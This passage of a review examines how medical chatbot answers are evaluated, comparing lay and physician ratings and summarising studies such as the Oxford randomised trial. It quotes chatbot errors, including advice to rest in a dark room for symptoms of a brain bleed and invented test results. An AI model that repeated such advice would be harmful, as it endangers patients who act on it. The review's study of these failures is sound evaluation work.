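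Newer models still depend on these facts. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) gave five models only some of each patient's symptoms in 1,034 cases and asked for a diagnosis. In a second condition, a separate program asked for the missing symptoms and passed the replies to the models.

| Model | Right broad category, some symptoms | Exact diagnosis, some symptoms | Exact diagnosis, after questions |
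|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 1.6% | 62.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.2% | 1.5% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 0.6% | 57.7% |

The models usually identified the type of illness but rarely the specific illness. The researchers designed the cases so that nobody could determine the diagnosis from the symptoms shown, which makes the improvement much larger than one would expect with ordinary messages. Even so, a model that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have been right 29% of the time, because that diagnosis was so common in the set.

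The same researchers tested whether models could judge if a food was safe for someone with an undisclosed health condition. This task is closer to individual advice, and the extra facts helped less consistently. With them, Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 6 of 186 unsafe foods instead of 42, and GPT-5.5 approved 14 instead of 22, but Gemini 3.1 Pro approved 26 instead of 5. Without the facts, Gemini had been more cautious and had also warned people off more foods that were safe for them.

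A model can have the relevant medical knowledge and still fail to apply it to a patient's case. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored 38 models on 2,756 cases from online medical communities, using criteria drawn from physicians' replies. GPT-5.2 did best, with 39.2% of the available marks. GPT-4.1 then classified the causes of the 100 worst answers from each leading model. Between 35% and 48% of these failures came from neglecting the patient's circumstances or failing to combine them with medical knowledge. Another 22% to 32% came from applying a guideline too broadly. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for at most about 8%.

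This differs from the 2023 medication study, in which ChatGPT misidentified insulin as a painkiller. A single model classified the failures, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between 35% and 8% is large. If that difference is real, current models are more likely to recommend a standard drug that is wrong for the patient than to misstate what the drug does.

### Changing guidelines

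The difference between ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease changes little from year to year, but treatment recommendations change. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from European urology guidelines. The 2024 version suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract. The 2025 version removed that suggestion after the drug lost its US approval for that cancer. A model trained mainly on older texts could still recommend the drug.

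Letting the model look up the current guideline solves only part of the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes but fully carried over only 77.9% of them into its own recommendations. A smaller model's errors included leaving out an important condition and stating a recommendation too strongly.

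An incomplete update can still be clinically correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations were clinically correct 91.6% of the time. Two clinicians checked the smaller model's answers and judged 61 of 144 incomplete updates clinically incorrect.

Outdated advice probably explains little of the difference in patients' ratings. In the cancer study, it caused few of GPT-4's errors, and most patients couldn't have recognised it. It also seems to matter less than whether the advice fits the person. On cases from January 2026, giving GPT-5.2 access to outside medical sources raised its *LiveMedBench* score only from 36.8% to 37.2%, although some weaker models gained several points.

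### Choices that depend on the patient's wishes

Some treatment questions have no single right answer, even for a doctor with the full record. A patient whose stomach reacts badly to metformin might put up with the nausea to avoid injections, or might accept almost any alternative to stop it. A chatbot that hasn't been told which the patient prefers can list the options, which is accurate but doesn't help the patient choose. It can also pick one, which may feel more helpful but be wrong for that patient.

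*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests whether models take such wishes into account. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 the same clinical cases with different statements from the patient. In one version, the patient said that quality of life mattered more than length of life, and in a control version the patient stated no preference. Other statements concerned risk, cost, the burden of treatment, natural remedies and how much say the patient wanted. Each model had to rate how aggressive its recommendation was, from 1 to 5, and report whether the patient's values had influenced it.

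Comparing a chatbot's recommendations for patients with different priorities is more informative than relying on its claim to have considered those priorities. A chatbot can write "since quality of life matters to you" and then recommend what it would have recommended to anyone. Patient raters could easily score that sentence highly for empathy and intent, because they see only one version of the answer.

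### Hedged answers

He and colleagues suspect that patients rated GPT-4o's treatment answers lower because of words like "possibly" and "approximately", and that the doctors' more definite language convinced them. The patients' comments mention brevity and focus, so the explanation about hedging is the researchers' interpretation. It is plausible because people who ask what to do usually hope for a definite reply.

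If a chatbot lacks the facts to decide, some hedging is correct, even if someone like the woman on apixaban would prefer a definite timetable. Treatment answers can therefore score lower on helpfulness because they are appropriately cautious, and a developer who trained a chatbot to raise the score might only make it more confident.

*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested seven models as assistants to patients carrying out medical care, such as changing a wound dressing. In one case, the patient was trying to identify a packet that the assistant couldn't see. The better replies left open what the assistant couldn't know but helped the patient act on something they could observe, which is a better way to handle uncertainty than adding "possibly" to each sentence. Giving the models more medical and procedural information reduced errors in all seven but didn't eliminate them.

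A treatment answer can tie each piece of advice to a fact the person can check. For example, it might say, "If your dentist is removing one tooth and your kidneys are healthy, you will probably be told to keep taking the tablets." This advice is conditional, but the person can use it when they call the surgery.

### Giving a model the patient's health record

If missing facts are a large part of the problem, supplying the medical record should help. Sayres, Chen and colleagues tested this at Google with Gemini 3.0 Flash in *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026). They took 2,257 questions from web searches, chatbot conversations and patients' calls to their healthcare team, and paired them with records stripped of identifying details, choosing records that made each question plausible.

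Gemini answered each question three times, first without the patient's record, then with a summary of the patient's age, sex, conditions and medicines, and finally with the full clinical notes. The summaries averaged 269 words and the full notes nearly 13,000. Clinicians who could see the full record rated the answers to 95 of the questions on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Clinicians' mean rating | No record | Summary | Full notes |
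|---|---|---|---|
| Overall helpfulness | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Actionability | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Agreement with medical consensus | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The short summary gave all the benefit the clinicians could detect. Agreement with medical consensus was already high without a record and didn't change significantly with one. As in the cancer patients' ratings of GPT-4, answers could be accurate but not very useful to the person asking.

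Automated graders scored all the questions and found a benefit for all three sources, including the short web searches. If a woman's record shows a persistently fast heartbeat (tachycardia), weight loss and chronic fatigue, a good answer to "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" should connect the three, even though the question looks like a request for general information.

Records also led to new kinds of errors. The automated graders found mistakes about time in 2.8% of answers based on summaries and 5.7% of those based on full notes. For example, Gemini treated discontinued medicines as current, and attributed a laboratory culture taken in November to an infection from August. When someone asked about a mammogram that wasn't in the summary, it invented the results. When asked how to treat red skin, it considered only causes already in the record, which the clinicians thought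 could be harmful. Having a model criticise and revise the flagged answers removed 98% of the mistakes about time.

The length of full notes may be part of the difficulty. In *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a test of clinical decisions in obstetrics and gynaecology, Gemini 3 Flash got 79.1% right when given only the relevant evidence. It and the other models did much worse when they had to find that evidence in the patient's whole history.

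In the Google study, clinicians rather than patients rated how helpful the answers were. The clinicians had the patient's record, so they could see what a generic answer had missed. A patient might not notice the omission, or might be unsettled if an answer about snoring mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis. Now that people can connect their health records to ChatGPT, a study could ask them to rate answers to their own questions with and without the connection.

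### How to divide a question set

Most of these studies sorted questions by topic, which puts "What is upadacitinib?" and "Should I stop taking upadacitinib?" in the same group. Sorting them by what a good answer depends on is more useful.

| Type | Example | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| General information | What does an HbA1c test measure? | Medical knowledge |
| Personal explanation | My HbA1c is 7.4%. Is that bad? | Also the person's diagnosis, age, treatment and earlier results |
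| Individual treatment | My HbA1c is 7.4% and metformin upsets my stomach, should I switch? | Also kidney function, other medicines, the dose and the person's wishes |

The middle group is needed because many real messages ask for an explanation of the person's own symptoms or results. In the cancer study, these messages were classed as education. Patients responded well to GPT-4's answers to them, but those answers contained more errors than its answers about decisions.

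For borderline questions, raters can imagine two patients who send the same words. If a careful doctor might give them different answers, the question is not general. By this test, "Can I take ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets?" is an individual treatment question. Two raters should sort the questions independently, before anyone sees the answers, and report how often they agreed. Messages that mix question types can form their own group, or the raters can score each question separately.

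Researchers should also record whether each message includes the facts needed to answer it. Better still, they can write two versions of each treatment question, one with the facts and one without, and give both to the chatbot and to doctors who don't know the patient. If the chatbot's answers rate higher with the facts, missing information was part of the problem. If the doctors' answers also rate poorly without the facts, the question was unanswerable as written. A third version that states the patient's preference would show whether the answer changes to fit it.

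The rating instrument must also suit the type of question. *Quality and Readability of Four AI Chatbots Answering Search-Derived Patient Questions* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for judging written information about treatment. Most of the patient questions it tested weren't about treatment, which limited what the comparison could show.

A study needs enough questions of each type. Suppose patients find 80% of doctors' answers helpful for both general and treatment questions, while for a chatbot the figures are 80% for general questions and 65% for treatment questions. By the same formula as before, assuming independent ratings and 80% power, a study needs about 135 answers from each source to detect the 15-point gap on treatment questions. To show that this gap is larger than the one on general questions, it needs about 250 answers from each source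 for each type, or 1,000 in total. A study with ten questions per topic can therefore detect only very large differences.

Researchers should report results for each type separately, because an overall score depends on the mix of question types. Given the trust ratings in the cancer study, GPT-4 would score 72% and the doctors 81% on a set with 80% education and 20% decision-making messages. With the mix reversed, GPT-4 would score 56% and the doctors 90%, even though the ratings for each type would be the same. If an overall figure is necessary, it should weight each type by how often the chatbot's intended users ask that type of question.

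## Whether lay raters notice wrong or harmful answers

If patients usually marked down dangerous answers, such as the timetable for stopping apixaban, a high helpfulness score would be some evidence that an answer was safe. Researchers can test whether they do by having lay people and clinicians rate the same answers.

### Sixteen answers that physicians flagged

Armbruster and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from a German website where patients write to specialists, with 20 each on trauma surgery, general surgery, paediatrics, internal medicine, and ear, nose and throat problems. In August 2023 they put each question to GPT-4 in a new chat and asked it to write as a physician would. They removed phrases that revealed who had written an answer.

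The 64 patients rated each answer from one to five stars for empathy and for whether it would have helped them. Three physicians from the relevant specialty rated the same two qualities and judged whether the answer was correct or contained potentially harmful advice.

| | GPT-4 | Website's physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, rated by patients | 4.04 | 2.98 |
| Empathy, rated by patients | 4.18 | 2.70 |
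| Correctness, rated by physicians | 4.51 | 3.55 |
| Potentially harmful, judged by physicians | about 5% | 16.6% |

Patients therefore preferred the source that physicians also considered more correct and less often harmful, so patients' ratings alone would have been enough to pick the safer one.

Patients' ratings of usefulness and empathy did not differ between the GPT-4 answers that physicians flagged as potentially harmful and the rest. Of the 100 answers, 16 were flagged by at least one physician. Physicians rated these lower than the others for usefulness (3.93 versus 4.59) and correctness (3.84 versus 4.62). The sample was probably large enough to show a difference in patients' ratings, since each answer had about 20 of them. If the answers' average patient ratings had a standard deviation of half a point, a drop as large as the one in physicians' usefulness ratings would have been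 nearly five standard errors.

Armbruster and colleagues never asked patients about harm, so their data don't quite support their conclusion that patients cannot recognise potentially harmful advice by themselves. A patient can find an answer useful and still intend to check part of it with a doctor.

The physicians' flags are also doubtful. Fifteen of the 16 flagged answers had a flag from only one of the three physicians, and one had two, for a total of 17 flags in 300 judgements (5.7%). If each physician had flagged 5.7% of answers at random, we would still expect about 16 answers with at least one flag and about one with two or more. The data therefore show no sign that the physicians agreed about harm more often than chance would predict, though there are too few flags to rule out some real agreement.

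The physicians' lower usefulness scores are partly circular, because the physician who called an answer harmful also scored its usefulness. If only one of three physicians lowers their score, by two stars, the average falls by about 0.66. So patients may often have missed problems that two of the three physicians also missed.

Some of the problems would be very hard for a patient to notice. Physicians mostly objected to too much or too little treatment or diagnosis, or to poor explanation. Armbruster and colleagues give the example of gallstones larger than 3 cm, which are more likely to lead to cancer. A reader who doesn't already know this would see nothing wrong with an answer that leaves it out.

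### Answers sorted by accuracy

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, sorted answers by accuracy before showing them to lay people. Their preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives the full results. They took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online healthcare platform, and generated another answer to each question with a pre-ChatGPT version of GPT-3.

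Four physicians judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers used these judgements to class 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. They selected 30 answers from each group, along with 30 doctors' replies to other questions. They recruited 300 people online for three experiments, and each person read ten questions, each with one answer.

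In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the same as chance. Their average confidence was between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the second experiment, participants rated answers without being told the source. They imagined asking their own doctor the question and said whether they would follow the advice.

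| Lay ratings (1 to 5 unless marked) | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answer | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

Participants rated low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' replies, with no significant differences. The differences between high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers weren't significant either, but the high-accuracy answers scored higher on validity, trust, completeness and willingness to follow the advice, so participants may have noticed something. If they did, it hardly changed their intention to follow the advice, which differed by only 0.15 points.

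An answer could also be labeled "low accuracy" without any physician having found a false statement in it. Physicians were told to choose "maybe" when information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation, and an answer with three "maybe" ratings and one "yes" counted as low accuracy. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When three of them later rated the doctors' replies as well, they scored the AI's answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors' replies. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. Some answers may therefore have ended up in the low-accuracy group because the physicians distrusted AI, which would make it harder for lay people to tell the groups apart.

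Even so, one of the published examples shows how little information a lay reader may have for judging an answer. Someone asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, and explained that the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and that the treatment is a drainage tube. GPT-3 answered in one sentence that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. GPT-3's answer sounds careful to readers who don't know what causes the condition.

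### Newer models

Later models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 did, so lay raters have fewer to notice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write concise answers to 30 posts from r/AskDocs. Ten lay people and five physicians rated all 90 answers without knowing which model had written them. The lay raters scored actionability (whether the advice gave clear steps they could take), ease of understanding and trustworthiness.

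| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Potential harm (physicians, lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability (lay) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness (lay) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Ease of understanding (lay) | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

Afolabi and colleagues' statement that lay ratings barely separated the models is true of trustworthiness but not of actionability. Lay raters scored GPT-5 0.71 points above Gemini on actionability, a wider gap than the 0.54 points between them on physicians' accuracy ratings. Both sets of ratings also put the three models in the same order. As in the German study, lay people and physicians favoured the same source.

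For individual answers from the same model, the correlation between lay actionability and physicians' harm ratings was much weaker, between −0.11 and 0 for all three models. This is partly because the ratings were noisy. The intraclass correlation for the averaged scores was 0.49 for the physicians and 0.50 for the lay raters. With scores this unreliable, even two perfectly correlated qualities would show a correlation of only about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.5. Correcting for this would change −0.11 to about −0.22, which is still weak.

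Trustworthiness may be a better signal. For GPT-5, its correlation with harm was −0.34, and the same correction would make it −0.68. But with 30 answers, even −0.34 is not statistically significant, and for Claude the correlation was −0.01. The lay raters averaged about 25 years old and were mostly well educated, so they might notice more than many patients would.

Patients' ratings may therefore help identify the safer of two chatbots without identifying its dangerous answers. This depends on the chatbot that writes better also being safer, which was true in both of these studies but may not be true of other chatbots.

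### When people are asked about accuracy directly

Lay people do better when the errors are blatant and someone asks them about accuracy. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short AI-written exchanges between a user and a chatbot about chest pain, a rash, a headache with visual disturbance, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers classed the advice as accurate in ten exchanges and inaccurate in five, without having a clinician check it.

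Unlike the patients in the German study, these participants rated bad advice clearly lower than good advice. On average, 75% agreed that the accurate advice was accurate, and 23% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. Their average ratings of whether they would follow the advice ranged from 2.4 to 3.8 out of 7 for inaccurate advice and from 4.3 to 5.9 for accurate advice.

The study's design made wrong answers easier to notice. Participants read the three exchanges about each problem one after another, so they saw wrong advice alongside advice that contradicted it, whereas people who ask a chatbot a question usually see only one answer. For example, just before the wrong reply about chest pain, participants read one that told the user to call emergency services because it could be a heart attack. Even so, 27% judged the wrong reply accurate.

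In Denecke and Gabarron's study, 77% of participants rejected the wrong advice about heartburn, but only 42% rejected the wrong advice about chest pain. These figures don't support their suggestion that people spot false reassurance more easily when a symptom, such as chest pain, is widely known to be dangerous. The wording may matter more. The wrong advice about heartburn was to ignore it because "heartburn is never dangerous", a sweeping claim that is easy to doubt. The wrong advice about the headache was to rest and drink water, with eye strain or dehydration as the suggested cause. This sounds like common sense, and 36% of participants thought it was accurate.

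To see how these results differ from Shekar's, suppose that 10 of every 100 answers are faulty and we keep only the answers that a lay rater approves.

| | Sound answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Faulty share of the approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekar and colleagues, "valid" | 95% | 87% | 9.2% |
| Denecke and Gabarron, "accurate" | 75% | 23% | 3.2% |

With the approval rates from Shekar's experiment, lay approval lowers the share of faulty answers only from 10% to 9.2%. With Denecke and Gabarron's rates, it cuts the risk by about two thirds, but the raters also withhold approval from a quarter of the sound advice. Real chatbot errors are probably more like those in Shekar's experiment, because current models seldom give advice as crude as "just ignore it".

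A better test would use pairs of answers that are identical except for one error that clinicians have confirmed, such as a wrong dose or a missing warning sign. Each rater would see only one version. Because both versions would have the same topic and style, the difference in helpfulness scores would show how much the error lowered them. Researchers could also ask, "Is there anything here you would check before acting on it?" This would separate raters who didn't notice the error from those who noticed it but still found the answer useful.

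### What lay raters respond to

Lay people can judge clarity for themselves. In Shekar's second experiment, participants rated their understanding at 4.58 for GPT-3's high-accuracy answers, 4.48 for its low-accuracy answers and 3.97 for the doctors' replies, some of which had typing errors and clipped sentences. Clear writing helps patients, but it doesn't show that the content is right. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, physicians tended to give lower scores for accuracy (a correlation of −0.37) and completeness (−0.38) to the GPT-5 answers that lay people found easier to understand. Accurate advice sometimes needs conditions and exceptions that make it harder to read.

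Raters also favor longer answers. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers and rated them as more useful. Length can't explain the scores in Shekar's study, though, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

The most important sentence in a long answer can also be easy to miss. *MedRedFlag* (2026) examines how models respond when a patient's question rests on a false assumption. Physicians reviewed ten answers in which GPT-5 addressed the assumption and found that in three of them, at most 5% of the text did so. In one kind of case, a patient asks how to tell whether a dangerous change of diet is working, and the model warns against the diet but still explains what to monitor. A rater who wanted to know what to monitor could find this answer very helpful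 and pay little attention to the warning.

Tone had a large effect in the German study. GPT-4 scored higher than the website's physicians by 1.48 points on empathy and 1.06 on usefulness. Patients found its flagged answers just as empathetic as its others, since an answer can sound kind whether its advice is good or bad.

The effect of confident wording is less clear. Participants in Denecke and Gabarron's survey generally thought the chatbot sounded confident, even in replies meant to be tentative, but some commented that words like "probably" and "maybe" made them trust the advice less. The researchers did not vary tone separately from accuracy, so the survey can't show how much a confident tone alone would add to trust.

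The stated source of an answer can also affect how much people trust it. In Shekar's third experiment, the researchers told participants at random that the answers came from a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. High-accuracy GPT-3 answers scored 4.55 for trustworthiness with the doctor label and 4.10 with either other label. The label made no significant difference to trust in low-accuracy answers, or to whether people would follow the advice in any group. With only about 33 people per label, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

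It makes sense for lay people to use these cues, because a clear and thorough reply from a person suggests that they know the subject and took some trouble over it. Fluency is a much weaker sign of knowledge in a language model, which writes fluently whether or not the content is right. For example, lay people found Med-PaLM far more helpful than its predecessor, even though clinicians found slightly more incorrect content in Med-PaLM's answers.

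### Patients as judges of their own needs

One could argue that patients can still judge whether an answer met their need, and that a clinician who disagrees is only guessing.

*Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework* (Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how such guesses can be wrong. Han and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to summarise the daily notes on 50 children in a heart intensive care unit. Ten parents of children with heart conditions and eight paediatric cardiologists rated the summaries on a four-point scale. Two parents and two cardiologists read each summary. The parents had no medical training, and none of the notes were about their own children.

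The cardiologists rated how helpful a summary would be for a patient's family at 2.97 on average. Parents gave statistically significantly higher ratings, averaging between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. Han and colleagues mention summaries that clinicians considered unhelpful and parents found very helpful. The parents' view should count for more here, because the question was about people like them. But parents couldn't tell whether a summary left out something important, and the cardiologists rated completeness at only 3.04 on average.

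Patients can also be stricter than oncologists. In the study of messages from people with cancer, patients distrusted hundreds of GPT-4's replies about treatment decisions that oncologists considered fully accurate. Oncologists alone would have passed those replies, even though the people they were meant for had little use for them.

An answer can satisfy experts and still lead to a bad outcome. *ReLay* (2026) cites work by Tanaka and colleagues on how lay readers may misinterpret advice that experts judged accurate, and then fail to act appropriately. For example, a patient told to "seek care if symptoms persist" might wait a month, when a clinician would assume a sensible number of days. Asking lay raters to describe in their own words what they would do next would reveal some of these misreadings to the clinicians who check for safety.

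### A joint scoring rule

Lay people and experts notice different things, so a study needs ratings from both and a way to combine them. Averaging is a poor choice because a high score for helpfulness shouldn't make up for a low score for safety, or the reverse. The timetable for stopping apixaban might score 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which averages 3, the same as a safe but mediocre answer that scores 3 for both.

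A better rule counts an answer as a success only if lay raters find it helpful and experts find it safe. The success rate is the share of all answers that pass both tests. The example below applies this rule to two invented chatbots that each answer the same 100 questions.

| Number of answers | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and safe (success) | 74 | 69 |
| Helpful but unsafe | 8 | 1 |
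| Safe but not helpful | 16 | 29 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| All helpful answers | 82 | 70 |
| All safe answers | 90 | 98 |

Chatbot A's helpfulness scores contain almost no information about safety. Of the 82 answers people found helpful, 8 (10%) were unsafe, compared with 2 (11%) of the 18 they didn't find helpful. The German study found roughly the same for GPT-4.

The percentage of answers that are both helpful and safe can't be calculated from the separate percentages for each. If lay raters judge 82 of 100 answers helpful and experts judge 90 safe, anywhere from 0 to 10 of the helpful answers could be unsafe, so between 72 and 82 are both helpful and safe. Lay raters and experts therefore need to score the same answers, and researchers should report how many fall into each combination of helpful or unhelpful and safe or unsafe.

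Chatbot A has the higher success rate, 74% against 69%, but it also gave eight unsafe answers that people liked, while chatbot B gave one. The success rate counts an unsafe answer that people might follow the same as a dull one they would ignore. Researchers should also report the share of answers that are helpful but unsafe, and set a limit on it in advance. Chatbot A would fail with a limit of 2%.

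Chatbot B wouldn't clearly pass either. With one helpful but unsafe answer in 100, the true rate could be as high as 5%. Even if experts found none in 100, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, a study would need about 150 answers to different questions, none of them helpful but unsafe.

The rule needs one cut-off for helpfulness and another for safety. An answer might count as helpful if more than half of the lay raters choose "very" or "extremely" helpful on a five-point scale. The safety cut-off is harder to set. In the German study, 16 of GPT-4's 100 answers would have failed if one flag were enough to fail an answer, but only one answer would have failed if two flags were required.

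A sensible compromise is for the experts to discuss any answer that one of them flags. The expert who flagged it explains what a reader might do after reading it, what harm could follow and which guideline the advice contradicts. The other experts then decide whether the answer fails, and record how serious and how likely the harm is. They should judge whether the answer hides or misstates a risk, not whether they would make the same choice. Some patients will accept a risk that their doctor wouldn't, and an answer that explains the risk honestly can still be safe.

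Finding wrong or harmful answers takes several experts, because one is unlikely to catch everything. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, three evaluators almost always agreed that the physicians' answers were better than ChatGPT's, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed much less about which answers contained factual errors, with an alpha of 0.486.

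Wrong answers can mislead experts too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes 46 physicians who answered medical questions with and without a language model. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it had one. Experts who check an answer for safety should therefore write down what they would advise before reading the answer, and compare the answer with a guideline they have looked up themselves.

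The workload for clinicians is manageable. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated 888 chatbot answers to 222 questions. If clinicians have little time, they can start with the answers that lay raters found helpful, since only those can count as successes and they include the unsafe answers that people are most likely to follow. Checking only these would reduce the number of answers for chatbot A from 100 to 82, but the study could then no longer report how many of all the answers were safe.

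When a study compares a chatbot with doctors, the doctors' answers need the same two tests. In *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, a study of questions about radiotherapy, a reviewer judged 16% of the model's answers and 13% of the clinicians' answers to be harmful. Without the second figure, readers might have assumed that all the clinicians' answers were safe.

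## Testing what people do after talking to a chatbot

An answer that lay raters find helpful and experts find safe can still fail in use. Raters see only the written question and reply, so their ratings don't show whether the patient left out something important or acted on the answer. If the woman on apixaban has weak kidneys, she may not mention them because she doesn't know that they affect how long the drug stays in her blood. Or she may read that she should keep taking her tablets but skip two because she is worried about bleeding.

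Few studies observe what people do after talking to a chatbot. In the symptom-checking research that Wang and colleagues reviewed, the evidence on following advice and seeking care was largely about what people intended to do.

### The Oxford study

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study at the University of Oxford that covers both steps. Three doctors wrote ten vignettes, which are cases that participants act out in place of a health problem of their own. The doctors revised each vignette until they agreed on the best disposition, or course of action: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case. The vignettes included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out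 what to report.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in the UK took part, most completing two vignettes. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website. Participants then chose a disposition and named the conditions they had considered. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

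The researchers also gave the vignettes directly to the models.

| | Relevant condition, model alone | Right disposition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversations with participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% | 68.6% |

Participants who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. The control group named a relevant condition in 47% of cases, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. Its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

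No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group on disposition. Each group gave 600 responses. If we treat these as independent, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is almost 6 percentage points, so the study rules out a large benefit from these chatbots but not a small one.

Participants who had used GPT-4o were still more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, so a survey of opinions alone would have made GPT-4o look successful.

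### Where the correct answers went missing

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole vignette, but in only 68.6% of their conversations with participants, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversations and the participants' final answers.

To explain the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and vignette. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Seven of these participants added symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be between about 36% and 70%.

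The models made mistakes too. Twice, a model focused its answer on one unimportant term in a message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail. In one conversation, a model gave the participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Some of the loss may also come from what participants asked. The researchers had asked the models directly for relevant conditions, but several participants asked closed questions like "Could this be related to stress?", which don't ask about other causes.

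The second loss was larger. On average, a model mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were on the list, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. This isn't surprising, because choosing between plausible illnesses takes medical training. Two participants seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

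Poor communication can't explain all the wrong dispositions. The models' own dispositions were correct only 56.3% of the time, so a participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong more than 40% of the time.

### Two similar messages and opposite advice

In one vignette, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

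Bean and colleagues present this as an example of models responding inconsistently to similar messages. But only the participant who got the correct advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, the detail that most strongly suggests a bleed. Lumley (2026), a statistician at the University of Auckland, points out that doctors learn which questions to ask people who don't know what is important, and sees no reason in principle why a chatbot couldn't learn to do the same.

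Both readings are partly right. A doctor would have asked how the headache began. But a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, so the advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail.

Someone who believed they had a migraine might still have rated that advice as very helpful.

### Objections to the Oxford study

The participants were acting. They were not in pain and earned £2.25, so they may have put less effort into the conversation than a frightened person would. But the doctors had already put the symptoms into plain words, which real patients have to do themselves. The results could therefore be worse or better than they would be with real patients, and only studies of real patients can show which.

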